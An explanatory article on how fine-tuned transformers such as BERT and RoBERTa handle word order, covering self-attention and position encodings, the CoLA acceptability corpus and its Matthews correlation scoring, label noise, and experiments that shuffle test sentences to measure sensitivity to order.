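# Word order and grammatical acceptability judgements in fine-tuned transformers

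## How a transformer represents word order

An acceptability judgement is a decision about whether a sentence sounds well formed to a native speaker. Linguists have long used these judgements as evidence about grammar. Since about 2018, computer scientists have also trained neural networks to make them, mostly on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of English sentences labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The networks are transformers, the type of model behind BERT, GPT and nearly every other current language model. English grammar depends heavily on word order, so a network that judges acceptability well should depend on it too. Researchers test this by rearranging the words or by altering the signal that marks each word's position.

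### Acceptability and grammaticality

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of the language, and acceptable if speakers find it natural. The two usually go together, but not always. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957, follows the rules of English syntax but strikes many people as odd. Paul McCartney's "this ever-changing world in which we live in" is ungrammatical because of the second "in", but few listeners object. Many linguists also treat grammaticality as a yes-or-no property and acceptability as a matter of degree, because plausibility and memory limits affect how a sentence sounds. Classifying sentences with only two labels leaves out these differences in degree.

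Word order matters in English because the language has few word endings that show who did what to whom. "He" and "him" differ, but "the cat" has the same form whether it chases or is chased. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, note that with a pair of names such as Sid and Mark, order establishes which is the subject in a language like English.

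The five words of "The cat chased the mouse", two of which are "the", have 60 distinct orders. Two of these are plainly good sentences, the original and "The mouse chased the cat". One or two more, such as "The mouse the cat chased", are acceptable only with a comma and a special emphasis. The rest are unacceptable, like "Cat the the chased mouse". A random shuffle therefore almost always makes the sentence unacceptable, and a classifier should change its answer when this happens. If the shuffle produces "The mouse chased the cat", the classifier should keep its answer, because the sentence is still good English even though its meaning has reversed.

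### Tokens and self-attention

A transformer processes text as tokens. A token is often a whole word, but a rarer word may be split into several subwords. For example, "rechased" might become "re" and "chased". BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, the model stores a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

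These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in that version. The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which replaces every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the sentence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are the token's rows in the tables Q, K and V. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second should contribute to the first. The layer divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the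 token's output is the weighted sum of the values.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the sentence be "cats chase mice", with vectors of two numbers each: cats = (2, 0), chase = (1, 1), mice = (0, 1). Suppose also that the three matrices leave vectors unchanged, so that each token's query, key and value are all equal to its vector. For "chase", the dot products are 2 with "cats", 2 with itself and 1 with "mice". After division by √2 and the softmax, the weights come to about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The new vector for "chase" is

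0.40 × (2, 0) + 0.40 × (1, 1) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (1.20, 0.60)

Reversing the sentence to "mice chase cats" gives the same three vectors, the same dot products and the same sum, (1.20, 0.60), because the formula does not use the order of the tokens.

A real layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. It adds the result to the original vector, rescales it, and passes it through a small feed-forward network. None of these steps adds information about word order, because the feed-forward network processes each token separately and with the same weights. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) prove in general, in *Position Information in Transformers*, that reordering the input to a stack of such layers only reorders its output.

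Older recurrent networks process words one after another, so word order is part of the computation, but an encoder such as BERT receives all its tokens at once. Ravishankar and colleagues write that without an added position signal, these models resemble "heavily overparameterised bags-of-words". A bag of words is the set of words in a sentence, including repeats, without their order.

### Position information

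BERT and its close relative RoBERTa use learned absolute position embeddings. The input vector for the token in place i is

xᵢ = W[wᵢ] + P[i]

where W[wᵢ] is the stored vector for the token wᵢ and P[i] is a second stored vector, which belongs to the place and not to the word. (BERT adds a third vector that marks which of two input sentences the token comes from.) In the toy sentence, let P[1] = (0, 1), P[2] = (0, 0) and P[3] = (1, 0). For "cats chase mice" the new vector for "chase" becomes (1.50, 1.00), and for "mice chase cats" it becomes (1.76, 0.74). The two sentences now differ inside the network, and later layers can make use of the difference.

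The weakness of this scheme is that the table P has no built-in measure of distance. Its rows start as random numbers, so any useful relation between row 5 and rows 4 and 6 has to be learned in training. Yet grammar depends mostly on where words stand relative to one another. In an example adapted from Dufter and colleagues, adding "Suddenly," before "the cat chased the mouse" gives every word of the clause a later position and a different position vector, but doesn't change the clause's grammar. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, asked whether models with learned tables still perform well after such shifts.

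Three other schemes are common:

- **Sinusoidal encodings** are also added to the token vectors, but a fixed formula of sine and cosine waves supplies the numbers. Vaswani and colleagues used them in the original transformer and found that learned vectors did about equally well.
- **Relative encodings** put the distance between two tokens directly into their attention score. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learned one set of vectors for each distance up to a limit. When they took these out and left their translation model with no position information, its score on the standard BLEU scale fell from 25.8 to 12.5.
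- **Rotary encodings**, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*, rotate each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so tokens in places 2 and 5 interact just as they would in places 102 and 105.

Most of the models in the acceptability experiments, such as BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Meta's open OPT models, date from 2018 to 2022 and use learned absolute embeddings. Most newer models do not. Rotary encoding is the default in current large language models, according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. Newer encoders use it too, including ModernBERT, a successor to BERT introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). A failure caused by the learned table P may therefore not occur in a model from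 2026.

### Masked and causal models

BERT is a masked language model. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define the method as hiding a word in the middle of a text and having the model guess it from the words on both sides. BERT's developers selected 15% of the tokens at random for the model to guess. They replaced most of these with a special mask token, swapped some for random tokens and left the rest unchanged.

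GPT-2 and most of today's chatbots are causal language models, which learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the attention layers set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

This restriction, the causal mask, provides some information about word order even without position vectors. In the toy sentence "cats chase mice" with its position vectors removed, a causal layer computes the new vector for "chase" from only "cats" and "chase" and gets (1.50, 0.50). In "mice chase cats", it uses only "mice" and "chase" and gets (0.67, 1.00). The bidirectional layer gave identical results for the two sentences.

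Some developers now rely on effects of this kind. Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no explicit position encoding in any layer. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it the first frontier model without one, as far as he knows. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how models can represent position without explicit encoding when some of their layers mix only nearby tokens. If a layer averages over a window of 64 tokens, the outputs for two neighbours share 63 of their 64 inputs, and outputs further apart share fewer. The similarity between output vectors therefore falls with distance, which later layers can detect. The experiments used models of up to 350 million parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3, but they did include the type of local layer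 that Kimi K3 has. In BERT, every token attends to every other in both directions, so the model depends entirely on its position embeddings to represent word order.

### From pre-training to a verdict

During pre-training, the long first phase, BERT learns to guess hidden words in unlabelled text. It also learns to decide whether one passage follows another. The text was a collection of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with 2.5 billion. Developers then fine-tune the same network by briefly continuing its training on labelled examples of a single task.

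For acceptability, the example is a sentence and the label is one of two classes. BERT places an extra classification token, CLS for short, in front of every input. CLS stands for no word, but it takes part in self-attention like any other token, so by the last layer its vector can hold information from the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues call this final vector C and add one new layer on top of it:

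probabilities = softmax(CWᵀ)

This W is a new matrix, unrelated to the token table above, with one row for each class. Multiplying C by W gives two scores. If they are 2.0 for "acceptable" and −1.0 for "unacceptable", the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the verdict is "acceptable". With two classes and vectors of 768 numbers, the new matrix has 1,536 entries, while the rest of the network has 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these together, because C is not a useful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. In a causal model, the classification layer has to use the last token's vector, because only the last token can draw on the full sentence.

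Fine-tuning involves far less training than pre-training. CoLA has about 8,500 training sentences, and Devlin and colleagues trained on each task's data for three epochs in batches of 32, which makes roughly 800 updates for CoLA. Most of the fine-tuned classifier's information about English word order therefore probably comes from pre-training. Experimenters can test this by disrupting word order in one phase and leaving it intact in the other.

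### Two ways to disturb the order

An experimenter can change either the order of the words or only the position information, at any of three stages.

| Stage | Changing the sequence of the words | Changing the position information |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train on a corpus of shuffled sentences, then fine-tune and test on normal ones | Train a model that has no position embeddings |
| Fine-tuning | Shuffle the labelled training sentences | Number the tokens of every training sentence from 101, then test with numbering from 1 |
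| Test | Give a normally trained classifier a shuffled sentence | Give the same classifier an intact sentence numbered from 101 |

In an encoder like BERT, shuffling the position numbers is equivalent to shuffling the words. Giving "cats chase mice" the position numbers 3, 2, 1 produces exactly the same input vectors as writing "mice chase cats" and numbering it normally. An experiment can study position information separately from word order only by making a change that no reordering could produce, such as adding 100 to every position number or removing the position vectors.

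The correct answer depends on the cell of the table. Shuffling a good sentence at test time nearly always changes the correct answer to "unacceptable". Renumbering its positions from 101 leaves the sentence itself unchanged, so any new verdict is an error. When pre-training was disturbed, the test sentences are normal and keep their labels, so a drop in the score measures how much the model needed natural word order, or position embeddings, while it was learning.

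Shuffling the words in fine-tuning data can make the labels wrong, depending on the task. A favourable film review usually remains favourable when its words are shuffled, so its label is still correct. An acceptable sentence from CoLA usually becomes unacceptable, so an experimenter who shuffles it and keeps the old label trains the classifier on a mislabelled example.

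## The CoLA corpus and what its score measures

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA. The corpus is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests that developers have used since 2018 to compare models. Almost every encoder since BERT therefore has a published CoLA score, which developers often treat as a measure of grammatical knowledge.

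### Where the sentences come from

Linguists argue about grammar with made-up examples, pairing a good sentence with a bad one marked by an asterisk. These examples suit a classifier well because the bad sentence usually has only one thing wrong with it and the linguist has already labelled it. Ordinary text would not work, because native speakers rarely write unacceptable sentences.

Warstadt and colleagues collected 10,657 such sentences from 23 publications. The largest source, an undergraduate syntax textbook, provided 1,965 of them. Other sources include Beth Levin's reference work on English verbs and John Robert Ross's 1967 dissertation on "islands", which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. Of all the sentences, 70.5% are acceptable, although the share ranges from 57% to 85% across sources.

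The labels come from the original authors wherever possible. Fewer than 3% of the examples were marked as doubtful instead of acceptable or unacceptable. The team dropped those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "\*?" as unacceptable. They also completed fragments, so that "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover", which is still unacceptable. They replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, changing "unscrews" to "detaches" in "That new handle unscrews easily".

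The corpus contains three broad kinds of violation. It excludes four other kinds of starred example because a classifier could not fairly judge them from the sentence alone.

| In CoLA? | Type | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Morphological | Maryann should leaving. | "Should" needs "leave" |
| Yes | Syntactic | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | "What" has moved out of "potatoes and what", an island |
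| Yes | Semantic | Kim persuaded it to rain. | Nobody can persuade the weather |
| No | Pragmatic | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | Only knowledge of ladders makes it odd |
| No | Unavailable meaning | He loves John. | It cannot mean "John loves himself" |
| No | Prescriptive | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | It breaks only a rule taught in school |
| No | Invented word | This train is arrivable. | Models of the time had no vector for "arrivable" |

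The division into training, development and test data has an unusual feature. Six of the 23 sources supply no training sentences at all.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain (17 sources) | 8,551 | 527 | 530 |
| Out-of-domain (6 sources) | none | 516 | 533 |

The paper gives an in-domain subtotal of 9,515, but its 17 in-domain sources add up to 9,608, which matches the split. A classifier that memorises its training sentences will do badly on both test sets, while one that has learned only the topics common in the 17 training sources will do worse on the out-of-domain set than on the in-domain set. The test labels are private, so many later studies report results on the 1,043 development sentences instead.

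### Matthews correlation

Because about 70% of the sentences are acceptable, a classifier that answers "acceptable" every time is right about 70% of the time. It has learned nothing about grammar. CoLA's standard measure is therefore the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, the label and the prediction:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

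TP is the number of acceptable sentences the classifier accepts, and TN is the number of unacceptable sentences it rejects. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and predictions unrelated to the labels score 0 on average.

Suppose a classifier judges 100 sentences with these results:

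| | Judged acceptable | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 70 acceptable sentences | 63 | 7 |
| 30 unacceptable sentences | 15 | 15 |

Its accuracy is 78%. Its MCC is

(63 × 15 − 15 × 7) / √(78 × 70 × 30 × 22) = 840 / 1,898 ≈ 0.44

If the classifier instead accepts everything, TP becomes 70, FP becomes 30, and the other two counts are zero. Accuracy is still 70%, but the numerator is 70 × 0 − 30 × 0 = 0. The denominator is also zero, and by convention the score is then 0. Randomly answering "acceptable" 70% of the time does no better, because the expected counts are 49, 21, 21 and 9, and 49 × 9 − 21 × 21 = 0.

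Many papers multiply the MCC by 100, so 0.44 becomes 44, but this isn't a percentage of correct answers. Accepting a bad sentence and rejecting a good one both lower the MCC, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. To find out whether a model wrongly rejects good sentences, an experimenter has to look at the four counts of correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections.

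### The first results

Transformers were still new in 2018, and the first CoLA classifiers were recurrent networks. For comparison, Warstadt and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which added up the vectors of the words in a sentence and passed the sum to a small network, so it had no information about word order.

| | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.063 | 0.096 |
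| Best recurrent model | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Average human | 0.644 | 0.738 |

The bag-of-words classifier judged only about half of the sentences correctly, fewer than if it had accepted them all. The best recurrent model reached 77% accuracy in-domain, only about seven points better than accepting every sentence, so accuracy is a poor guide here.

Word order was directly involved in training that recurrent model. Before it saw any of CoLA, it learned to tell real sentences in the British National Corpus from fakes. A language model generated some of the fakes, and the team made the others by moving a random subset of the words in real sentences, as in "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" The team then froze this network and trained a small classifier on top of it with CoLA's labels. A similar network trained on CoLA alone scored 0.278 in-domain and 0.155 out-of-domain,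 so the earlier training helped most with unfamiliar sources.

CoLA's training sentences seem to add less. When the team cut the training set to 300 sentences, the classifier kept much of its performance. They concluded that training on CoLA mainly teaches a model to use grammatical knowledge it already has. This supports the view that a fine-tuned classifier gets most of its information about English word order from pre-training.

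### Subject, verb and object in five orders

CoLA mixes hundreds of constructions, so its overall score cannot show whether a classifier has learned the basic English order of subject, verb and object. Warstadt and colleagues tested this separately. They combined ten subjects, two verbs and five objects into 100 triples and wrote each triple in five orders:

- Bo read the book. (acceptable)
- Bo the book read.
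- Read Bo the book.
- Read the book Bo.
- The book read Bo.

They left out the sixth order, "The book Bo read", because a reader could take it as an emphatic sentence or as a noun phrase. The other five orders give the test 500 sentences, one in five of them acceptable. They expected most people to judge every sentence correctly.

On the five word orders, the recurrent classifiers' MCC ranged from 0.381 to 0.988. The top classifier had clearly learned the basic order. It used GloVe word vectors, which come from far more text than the British National Corpus contains. Yet on CoLA itself it scored only 0.300 in-domain and 0.135 out-of-domain. The classifier with the best CoLA score scored only 0.650 on the five orders.

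The GloVe classifier did badly on other simple contrasts, scoring 0.277 on subject-verb agreement ("My friends has to go") and 0.150 on reflexive pronouns ("I amused yourself"). Mastering basic English word order is evidently not enough for a good CoLA score, and models with higher scores do not necessarily handle word order better.

### Disputed labels and the human ceiling

To measure human performance, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics doctoral students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 of the development sentences. On average, a student agreed with CoLA's labels on 86% of these sentences. The students' majority vote agreed on 87%, with an MCC of 0.713.

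These figures are approximate. The paper's results table lists the majority's agreement as 87% for the in-domain half and 91% for the out-of-domain half, which would make the overall disagreement about 11%. With only 200 sentences, the sampling error is four or five points either way.

The students agreed with one another more than with the corpus. Each matched the majority verdict 93% of the time on average, with an MCC of 0.852, so careless judging alone does not explain their disagreement with CoLA. The team estimated that 1 to 2% of the sentences contain errors from scanning the original publications, which may have changed a word or lost an asterisk. They attributed the rest to missing context and to differences in dialect between the students and the linguists who wrote the examples. CoLA also inherits any bias that linguists' theories introduced into their judgements. CoLAC, a Chinese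 counterpart, uses native speakers' judgements instead because its builders considered them more reliable, according to *DaLA* (2025).

Because some of CoLA's labels are disputed, a classifier that always gave the students' majority answer would score about 0.71, even though those five speakers would find little fault with its answers. To score higher, a classifier has to predict the published label for some sentences where most of the students disagree with that label. It could do this by learning the habits of particular authors, since the in-domain test sentences come from the same 17 publications as the training data. Models can score above about 0.71, but the higher score isn't evidence of closer agreement with ordinary speakers.

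### Which constructions transformers handled

BERT and the first GPT, a causal model from 2018, did much better than the recurrent networks. To find out on which kinds of sentences, Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, labelled all 1,043 development sentences for 63 grammatical features, such as passives, relative clauses and reflexive pronouns. They fine-tuned each transformer 20 times from different random starts and excluded five BERT runs that failed with an MCC of 0. On the test set, the average scores were 0.582 for the larger version of BERT, 0.528 for GPT and 0.320 for the recurrent baseline.

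All three models did best on simple sentences like "John owns the book". The transformers did nearly as well as their overall average on sentences with less common argument structures, such as passives ("The earth was believed to be round") and verbs with three arguments ("Susan told her a story").

Questions and relative clauses were harder. In "What do you think I ate?", the word "what" is the object of "ate", but four words separate them. A classifier has to connect the two to see that "ate" is not missing an object. BERT and GPT handled such long-distance links much better than the recurrent model, but still did worse on sentences containing them than on most others. Their scores also fell steadily as sentences got longer.

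One feature that directly concerns word order is "dislocation". Warstadt and Bowman gave this label to 56 sentences in which a phrase is not in its usual place. Some are acceptable, like "Out of the box jumped a little white rabbit", and others are not, like "Mickey looked up it". The transformers beat the recurrent model by an especially wide margin on these sentences. This may be because self-attention links distant words directly, whereas a recurrent network has to carry information across all the words between them.

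This evidence is only suggestive, because fifty-six sentences is a small sample. The labels also record only that a construction is present, and that construction may have nothing to do with why the sentence is unacceptable. "Sally kissed himself" is unacceptable because of its reflexive pronoun, but a sentence can contain a correct reflexive and be unacceptable for another reason. Warstadt and Bowman also warn that a model's failure on a construction may come from CoLA's training data instead of from the pre-trained network.

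### Scores from BERT to 2026

Fine-tuned encoders have improved on CoLA since BERT, but less than their progress on other tasks might suggest. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares development scores for encoders of two sizes, taking several of the older figures from earlier papers. The smaller models in this selection have 110 to 152 million parameters and the larger ones 334 to 395 million. Scores are MCC × 100.

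| Model | Released | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 63.6 | 68.0 |
| ModernBERT | 2024 | 65.1 | 71.4 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 65.2 | 71.2 |

The three newest larger models are within 0.2 points of one another, and all are close to the 71.3 scored by the students' majority vote. The label noise may partly explain this. The scores are also somewhat inflated because, for the models they fine-tuned themselves, Park and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and chose the best using the same development sentences on which they reported the result.

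Differences of a few points are weak evidence about grammar. On 1,043 sentences, sampling error alone is roughly two points for a score near 60. Scores also depend on the fine-tuning method. *ProLand* (2026) reports average CoLA scores from 64.1 to 68.9 for seven ways of fine-tuning the same pre-trained encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base. That range is nearly as large as the gap between the smaller versions of BERT and ModernBERT.

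The choice of pre-training task can have an even larger effect. Some encoders, starting with ELECTRA in 2020, learn by replaced-token detection. A small generator network replaces some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the main network classifies each token as original or replaced. Since the replacements are often close in meaning to the originals, the main network has to learn which of several similar words fits the context, as Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) explain in *ModernELECTRA*.

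Park and colleagues continued training a 150-million-parameter masked language model on this task. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other GLUE tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. They argue that deciding whether a word belongs in its context is the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a sentence is acceptable. They therefore left CoLA out when they compared the two pre-training tasks.

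Their result is a reason to interpret CoLA gains cautiously, since a ten-point gain can come from practice at a very similar task, with little change in what the model can do elsewhere. *MaBERT* (2026), for example, presents a new encoder whose largest and steadiest gains are on CoLA, and interprets them as greater sensitivity to acceptability and "syntactic regularities". That interpretation may be right, but the CoLA gains alone don't establish it.

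### How much of CoLA is about word order

Neither CoLA paper reports how many sentences are unacceptable because their words are in the wrong order. *RuCoLA* (2022), a Russian counterpart, labels violations by type but groups word-order errors with agreement errors and missing words in one syntax category. Warstadt and Bowman's annotations, however, allow a rough estimate for English.

About 310 of the 1,043 development sentences are unacceptable. The annotations mark 145 of these as having an extra or missing word, a wrong inflection or a clash of meaning. If none of the 145 also has a word-order error, at most about 165 sentences do, or just over half of the unacceptable ones. The true number must be well below that, because many of the 165 have other faults. In "Carla slid at the book", for example, "slid" doesn't combine with "at" in this way.

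The "dislocation" label suggests a lower figure. Even if all 56 sentences with this label were unacceptable, they would make up only 18% of the total, although the label may miss some order errors.

Another way to identify an order error is to ask whether a speaker could repair the sentence just by rearranging its words. "Mickey looked up it" passes this test, because "Mickey looked it up" is fine. "Maryann should leaving" does not. The two CoLA papers print random samples that contain eight unacceptable sentences between them. Two of the eight are clearly repairable in this way:

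- "It was believed to be illegal by them to do that" can become "It was believed by them to be illegal to do that".
- "The more does Bill smoke, the more Susan hates him" improves if "Bill" comes before "does".

A third, "Us love they", could be reordered as "They love us", although Warstadt and Bowman classify it as an error of case. Most of the others need a word changed, added or removed. Eight sentences are far too few to give a percentage, but together with the "dislocation" count they suggest that order errors are a minority of CoLA's unacceptable sentences, perhaps a fifth or a quarter.

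The gain from replaced-token detection is consistent with this. The generator replaces words but never moves them, so the extra training that raised the CoLA score by ten points did not teach the model to detect misplaced words.

Word order matters for CoLA because a classifier often needs it to detect errors of other kinds. "Maryann should leaving" is wrong because "leaving" depends on "should", but "Maryann should be leaving" is fine because "be" stands between them. A bag of words contains some clues, such as the missing "be", but the 2018 bag-of-words classifier could hardly use them.

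Information about neighbouring words alone doesn't help much either. Warstadt and colleagues tested language models that predict each word from the previous one or two words, and used a threshold to turn their probabilities into acceptability judgements. These models had MCCs between 0.09 and 0.18. With the same method, a recurrent language model, which can use all the preceding words in the sentence, reached 0.253 in-domain and 0.238 out-of-domain.

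A good CoLA score is evidence that a classifier uses word order when it reads a normal sentence, but much weaker evidence about how it will classify a scrambled one. Most of CoLA's unacceptable sentences are close to acceptable, because linguists choose examples that isolate a single rule. They have little reason to include "Cat the the chased mouse" as an unacceptable example, since every theory of grammar would rule it out. A classifier fine-tuned on CoLA has therefore had little or no training on such sentences, and experimenters have to create them by shuffling words.

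## Shuffling the words of a test sentence

The simplest way to find out whether a classifier uses word order is to fine-tune it on ordinary text, shuffle the words of a test sentence and see whether its answer changes. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They used CoLA and five other GLUE tasks that have two possible answers:

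- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases of each other.
- RTE asks whether a text implies a given statement.
- QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

They shuffled only one sentence in each example: the question in QNLI, the statement in RTE, and the first sentence of the pair in QQP and MRPC. They cut the sentence into runs of one, two or three words (1-grams, 2-grams or 3-grams) and put the runs in random order, keeping the final punctuation mark in place. For example, a 3-gram shuffle turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?", and a 1-gram shuffle turned it into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

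Each classifier had its own test set. The team selected sentences of more than three words, kept those that the classifier classified correctly in their normal word order, and then removed random examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal. For RoBERTa on CoLA, 962 of the 1,043 development sentences had more than three words. RoBERTa correctly classified 638 of the 675 acceptable sentences but only 154 of the 287 unacceptable ones, so its final test set had 154 of each.

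Accuracy before shuffling is therefore 100% by construction, and guessing would give 50%. The team measured the effect of shuffling with a sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the accuracy on the shuffled examples, scored with their original labels, and b is the accuracy of guessing. If shuffling changes no answers, s is 0. If accuracy falls to chance, s is 1. For 1-gram shuffling, CoLA has p = 50.69, so s = 49.31 / 50 ≈ 0.99. QNLI has p = 89.42, so s = 10.58 / 50 ≈ 0.21.

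| Task | Test examples (RoBERTa) | Accuracy, 1-grams | Accuracy, 2-grams | Accuracy, 3-grams | s, 1-grams | s, 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 308 | 50.69 | 53.98 | 56.36 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| RTE | 144 | 75.69 | 81.89 | 85.18 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| QQP | 25,366 | 83.19 | 88.02 | 89.04 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MRPC | 202 | 83.89 | 87.10 | 89.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| SST-2 | 804 | 84.04 | 88.35 | 90.56 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
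| QNLI | 5,000 | 89.42 | 93.85 | 95.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The accuracies are averages over the three classifiers and ten random shuffles. QQP, MRPC and SST-2 are too close together for their ranking to mean much, but CoLA is far from all the others. The larger version of RoBERTa gave nearly the same result, with scores of 0.97 on CoLA and 0.18 on QNLI.

Shuffling longer runs had less effect on every task, presumably because more words kept their neighbours. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, studied this by moving words, subwords and single characters in GLUE examples in about 50 ways. They measured how far the characters moved and how many pairs of adjacent characters survived. The number of surviving pairs predicted the models' scores much better than the distance did. By this measure even a full word shuffle is mild, because it leaves the spelling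 of each word intact. Turning "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" lowered the score for adjacent pairs only from 1 to 0.92.

### The correct label after shuffling

The classifiers judged most of the shuffled CoLA sentences correctly, even though their measured accuracy was 50.69%, about what guessing would give. The scoring keeps the label of the original sentence, which for the acceptable half of the test set is nearly always wrong after a shuffle. A classifier that correctly changes its answer to "unacceptable" is therefore marked wrong.

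Suppose a classifier has judged 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable sentences correctly, and an experimenter shuffles all 200. Three of the acceptable sentences happen to come out as good sentences. The other 97 become unacceptable, and the 100 unacceptable sentences stay that way. The classifier then gives these answers:

| Sentences | Accepted | Rejected | Right by original labels | Right by corrected labels |
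|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 acceptable, still acceptable | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 97 acceptable, now unacceptable | 1 | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| 100 unacceptable, still unacceptable | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 102 | 197 |

Its accuracy is 51% and s is 0.98 when scored against the original labels, close to the real result for CoLA. Its accuracy is 98.5% against the corrected labels.

A good classifier should therefore have a sensitivity of 0.99 on CoLA, but this is also easy to achieve. A classifier that rejected all 200 shuffled sentences would be right about 197 of them without identifying the three good ones. The MCC with corrected labels distinguishes the two classifiers, at 0.57 for the one in the table and 0 for the one that rejects everything.

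Accuracy measured against the original labels can't confirm that the real classifiers behaved like this, since random guessing would also score about 50%. Pham and colleagues report that the classifiers called most shuffled sentences unacceptable, but they don't give separate figures for the two classes. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) report that a BERT classifier fine-tuned on normal CoLA sentences accepted only 114 of 967 development sentences (12%) after 2-gram shuffling and 185 (19%) after 3-gram shuffling. About 70% of the originals were acceptable, so BERT must have changed its answer on most of them.

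Shuffled sentences can still be grammatical, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues are too strict when they argue that BERT should have rejected all of them, especially for 3-grams. Half of CoLA's development sentences have seven words or fewer, so a 3-gram shuffle often moves only two or three pieces. "The cat slept on the mat yesterday" splits into "the cat slept", "on the mat" and "yesterday", and all six orders of these pieces are possible English sentences, so a classifier is right to accept "Yesterday the cat slept on the mat". The true error rate could be well below 19%, but measuring it would require a human check of the 185 accepted sentences.

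Some shuffled sentences are hard to label. RoBERTa rejected "Medea the poisoning phoenix denied", a shuffle of "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix", with 95% confidence. It accepted another shuffle, "poisoning the phoenix denied Medea", with only 53% confidence. This second shuffle has the structure of a sentence, with "poisoning the phoenix" as its subject, but it makes little sense.

El Mesbahi, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *On the utility of enhancing BERT syntactic bias with Token Reordering Pretraining*, shuffled the order of runs of one to five words and again kept the original labels. An ordinary BERT scored an MCC × 100 of 57.3 on intact CoLA sentences. On shuffled sentences, it scored 1.0 with one-word runs, 20.5 with two-word runs, 33.0 with three, 40.7 with four and 46.3 with five. More sentences stay acceptable when the runs are longer, and with five-word runs, a sentence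 of five words or fewer is a single run and cannot change. The original labels are therefore correct more often, so the rise in scores does not mean that BERT is better at judging 5-gram shuffles.

### Unchanged answers on the other tasks

On the other five tasks, at least 75% of the correct answers stayed correct after a 1-gram shuffle, and the classifiers' average confidence fell by only about two percentage points. The results were similar on STS-B, a seventh GLUE task, where a model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Shuffling one of the sentences lowered the correlation with the true ratings only from 89.67 to 87.80.

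Pham and colleagues expected a model that understands language to either reject a scrambled sentence or guess. On most of the tasks, it can reject the sentence by giving the negative answer, such as "not a duplicate". If a classifier never changes a negative answer, s is the share of positive answers that change. On that assumption, scrambling the questions left 79% of the QNLI classifiers' positive answers unchanged, and scrambling the statements left about half of the RTE classifiers' positive answers unchanged.

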